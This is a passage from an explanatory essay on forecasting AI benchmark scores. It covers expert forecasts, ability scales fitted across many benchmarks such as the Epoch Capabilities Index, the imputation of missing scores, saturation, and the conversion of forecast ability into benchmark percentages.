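The same panel may also have been too cautious about a measure that isn't capped at 100%. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos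 reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The year is not over, so the forecast could still prove accurate.

Forecasters erred in the other direction on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) opened in March 2025 and asked for the highest score before 2026. The median forecast was 64.6% with 14 forecasters. It fell to 55.4% with 24 and to 51.9% with 54, when the lower quartile was 40.1%.

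Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3% as the high score on 2 February 2026. That score appeared on a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, and Metaculus might have accepted a higher one from another source. If 38.3% was the right figure, the early forecast was 26 points too high and the later one almost 14, with odds too high by factors of 2.9 and 1.7. The early forecast would probably have been too high even if Metaculus had accepted a higher score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini's Deep Think failed to reach 50% on the exam about a week before it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

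## Forecasting general ability instead of one score

The ability behind a percentage score can keep improving after the score reaches its maximum. If forecasters could measure that ability on a scale with no upper limit, they could extend its trend past the point where any single benchmark saturates and then calculate the scores it implies. Several research groups have tried to build such a scale by combining results from many benchmarks.

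Earlier forecasts of this kind started from computing power. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) compared models' scores with the computation used to train them and found the scores moderately predictable. Scores tended to follow an S-shaped curve and were especially hard to forecast before they reached the steep part. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated ability from the scores alone. They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research.

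### One ability, two benchmarks

Ho and colleagues give each AI model one number for its ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the single-item formula from the discussion of MATH, applied to a whole benchmark with a slope added. So a score of 50% still means that ability equals difficulty. The slope is steep if the items are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

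Suppose the best model's ability rises by half a unit every year and there are two benchmarks. The narrow one has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 6, and the wide one has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Narrow benchmark | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
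| Wide benchmark | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

On the narrow benchmark, the score hardly moves in the first year, rises by 90 points in the next two, and then hardly moves again. Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only that score would see a breakthrough followed by stagnation. The score on the wide benchmark takes much longer to rise through the same range.

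Both scores are 5% in year 1, but a year later one is 50% and the other is 12%. A low score by itself therefore gives little idea of what comes next. The year 0 scores would help if they were precise, but on a 100-item test they differ by only two correct answers, zero versus two.

On each benchmark, the log odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line over time. The yearly rise is the benchmark's slope times the yearly growth in ability, so the odds grow by a factor of 20 a year on the narrow benchmark and 2.7 on the wide one. A forecaster who extends a single benchmark's record has to estimate that product from a few data points. With the combined model, she can estimate the growth in ability from many benchmarks and the slope from every AI model tested on this one, including weak models that never held a record.

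### Fitting the model and testing it

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

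They tested the fit with ten-fold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so the typical error (its square root) was about 10 percentage points.

An alternative version of the model did equally well, with an error of 0.0095. In that version, the score rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at 0% and 100%. The two versions differ most near the maximum, which is the range that matters here. If both are equally steep at 50%, the straight line reaches 100% at an ability where the S-curve is still at 88%. The existing scores fit both shapes about equally well, so the S-curve's slow approach to the maximum is mostly an assumption.

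Cross-validation also hides scores at random, so it doesn't test whether the model can predict later years. To forecast those, Ho and colleagues measured how fast ability had grown. Among models that set a record on release, it rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that trend continues, the best model would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, which is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above GPT-4.

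They then repeated the exercise as if it were September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. Including models from before 2023 lowered the estimated growth to 0.42 units a year and made the underestimate larger.

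### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The record on this index has risen steadily, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an average of 14.9 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to all the record models in that period, and it rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models without long reasoning. The largest step was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and no later step exceeded 3.2.

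Scores on single benchmarks rose far more abruptly than the index. Minerva raised the MATH record by 43 percentage points in one announcement, and the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Each benchmark's score rises steeply for a year or two, and the index draws on one benchmark after another as they go through this period. Averaging over many tests also smooths out lucky results. The index's straight trend isn't built into the method, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

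Fitting a straight line to past data does not show that the line would have predicted them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of growth curve by fitting each to the data up to a cutoff date, measuring its errors on later models, and repeating this with later cutoffs. The main comparison covered the six months after each cutoff. On three of four measures of ability, including the ECI, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be in the long run. A forecaster in mid-2024 also could not have fitted the second line, because there were no reasoning models yet.

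She could have missed badly. Suppose that in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record index value of 130, she had drawn a line from an earlier model's value and extended it to August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150.

| Starting model | Index value | Growth per year | Forecast for August 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 109.7 | 15.4 | 147.4 | 150 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.0 | 133.4 | 150 |

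The two starting models came out less than three weeks apart. GPT-4 is the better choice because Epoch AI considers it the first model in the data that was truly at the frontier, but it gives a much worse forecast. On a benchmark where each index point adds 0.3 to the log odds, an error of 16.6 points would mean forecasting 50% when the result is 99%. Removing the maximum therefore doesn't protect a forecaster from a change in the pace of progress. The calculation also makes both lines look slightly more accurate than they should, because it uses index values from September 2026, which are based on more test results than anyone had in 2024.

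### Filling in missing scores

If one ability explains most scores, a model's results on a few benchmarks should predict its results on the others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested this with public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, although only 23.3% of the possible scores existed. Its method, BenchPress, describes each model by two numbers instead of one, and each benchmark by how much its scores depend on each number. It estimates the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle.

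The researchers compared seven ways of transforming the scores, each with twelve prediction methods. Of the methods that could predict every missing score, the best used log odds instead of raw percentages, which keeps predictions below 100%. For example, suppose model A scores 40% on one benchmark and 85% on another, and model B scores 70% on the first. Adding B's 30-point lead to A's second score would predict 115% for B. B's odds on the first benchmark are 3.5 times A's, and multiplying A's odds on the second by 3.5 predicts a score of 95% for B.

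When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Some of that error is noise that no method could remove. Rerunning the same test can change a score by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five. When they predicted from a well-chosen set of five benchmarks, the median error on the remaining scores fell to 3.93 points. Near the top of the scale, an error of 4.6 points can make the predicted odds of a correct answer about half the true odds, as when the prediction is 90.4% and the true score is 95%.

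BenchPress estimates missing scores for existing models rather than forecasting the scores of future ones. The test closest to a forecast used 27 newly released models. For each one, the researchers trained the method only on data from before the model's release, and the median error was 4.83 points. But they also gave the method five of the new model's own scores, which a forecaster working a year ahead would have to predict as well.

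On the invented narrow benchmark, a model with an ability of 2.5 scores 95%, and one with an ability of 2.0 scores 50%. If the best model's ability will be 2.5 in year 3, a forecaster who expects 2.0 will predict a score 45 points too low, even if she knows the curve relating ability to score perfectly. Most of the difficulty in the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 came from predicting ability.

Estimating missing scores can still improve a forecast's starting point. For example, the AI Digest respondents might have realized that the Cybench record they saw was too low if they had estimated o1's score from its results on other tests. Forecasters can also estimate how leading models would do on a test such as MMLU that their developers no longer report, although these estimates wouldn't count toward a question about the published record.

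### Whether ability is one number

Models with the same overall ability can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their model predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where a model has to recognise places in pictures, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A forecast of the SWE-bench record based on general ability could therefore be too low if one company concentrates on programming.

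However, these differences are usually small compared with the gap between weak and strong models. In the BenchPress data, two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of which test multi-step work with tools, and found that a single factor explained most of the variation. They selected 12 benchmarks, and each of the others ranked the models similarly to at least one of those 12. Some specialised tests, such as FinanceAgent, remained hard to predict from the rest.

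This evidence is weaker for record scores than for scores in general. The eight models ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest available, and a range that wide makes a common factor look dominant. The few models that compete for a record are close in general ability, so their particular strengths have more effect on which one wins and by how much. Ho and colleagues suggest that extending a benchmark's own trend may work better when the benchmark has an unusual profile.

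Companies might also train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks they don't. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI similarly warns that the measures on which it found faster growth mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve.

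### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

A combined scale still depends on its benchmarks, and a saturated benchmark adds almost no information about the best models. On the narrow benchmark above, a model with an ability of 3 scores 99.8% and one with an ability of 4 scores over 99.9%, a difference of about one answer on a 500-item test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models cannot be told apart statistically and their scores approach the highest level seen so far. They examined 60 text benchmarks and gave each an index from 0 to 1:

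exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, and the standard error measures how much that difference could vary by chance. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

In a regression that considered many properties together, the most consistent effects were that older benchmarks were more saturated and those with larger test sets were less saturated. The age effect was modest. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions, so this is weak evidence.

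The size effect follows partly from the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92%, the index is 0.86 on a test with 400 questions and 0.48 on one with 10,000. Large tests do separate close competitors better, but the finding doesn't show that their record scores keep rising for longer.

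The index measures only the gap between the top models, so five models that all score 30% also produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when the scores are far from the ceiling, and note that a new kind of model can end it. A high index therefore does not imply that the record will stop rising. The index cannot distinguish stagnation from scores near the actual ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling.

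Epoch AI deals with saturation by adding harder benchmarks and giving more weight to informative ones. The leading models' positions then depend on fewer and newer tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 but 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. The interval widens partly because uncertainty on the scale grows with distance from the two models whose values are fixed. Still, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

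Each new benchmark also has to be linked to the old ones through AI models that have taken both. This is hardest when the benchmark is new, because most models score near zero, and its difficulty and slope are hard to estimate from such scores. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts for them too low. Faulty items cause a similar error, because a statistical model that assumes a ceiling of 100% treats broken tasks as difficult ones. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks in more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken.

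Adding data can also change the index values of old models. A question about the future record therefore needs to specify which edition of the index will be used to resolve it, just as a question about FrontierMath has to specify the version of the test.

### From ability back to a score

To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster must convert her forecast of ability into a percentage, which is again limited by the benchmark's maximum. For 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's trend gives an index value of 170.0, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The table converts these values into scores on two invented benchmarks, where each index point adds 0.3 to the log odds. The last row assumes that faulty items limit scores on the easier benchmark to 95%.

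| | Lower end | Trend | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index value | 166.2 | 170.0 | 176.4 |
| Harder benchmark, difficulty 165 | 59% | 82% | 97% |
| Easier benchmark, difficulty 150 | 99.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Easier benchmark with a 95% ceiling | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Uncertainty about ability gives a 38-percentage-point range of forecast scores on the harder benchmark, but a range of less than one point on the easier one, where a mistake about the ceiling would make the forecast wrong by about five points. Forecasters should therefore focus on predicting ability while a benchmark is on the steep part of its curve, and on checking its items once leading models approach the top.

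The curve is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at a medium reasoning setting had an index value of 142.0. At that one level of ability, it scored 78% on a practice version of a competition mathematics exam and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, 3.2 points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath. A curve through these two FrontierMath scores would predict a score of about 80% for a model 9 points above GPT-5 mini. By the end of 2025 the best model was about that far ahead, but the FrontierMath record was only 40.7%. A careful forecaster would use more than two models, but a new benchmark may have few scores above zero.

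Individual scores scatter around even a well-fitted curve, typically by about 10 points in Ho and colleagues' test. A predictive distribution for a benchmark score has to include that scatter, cut off at the ceiling, as well as the uncertainty about ability.

A forecast must also allow for a year in which nobody sets a record, as Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH did. Epoch AI's interval describes the next model to raise the record, if one appears. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, the trend line rose by about 3 points while the record in the data stayed at 162.5.
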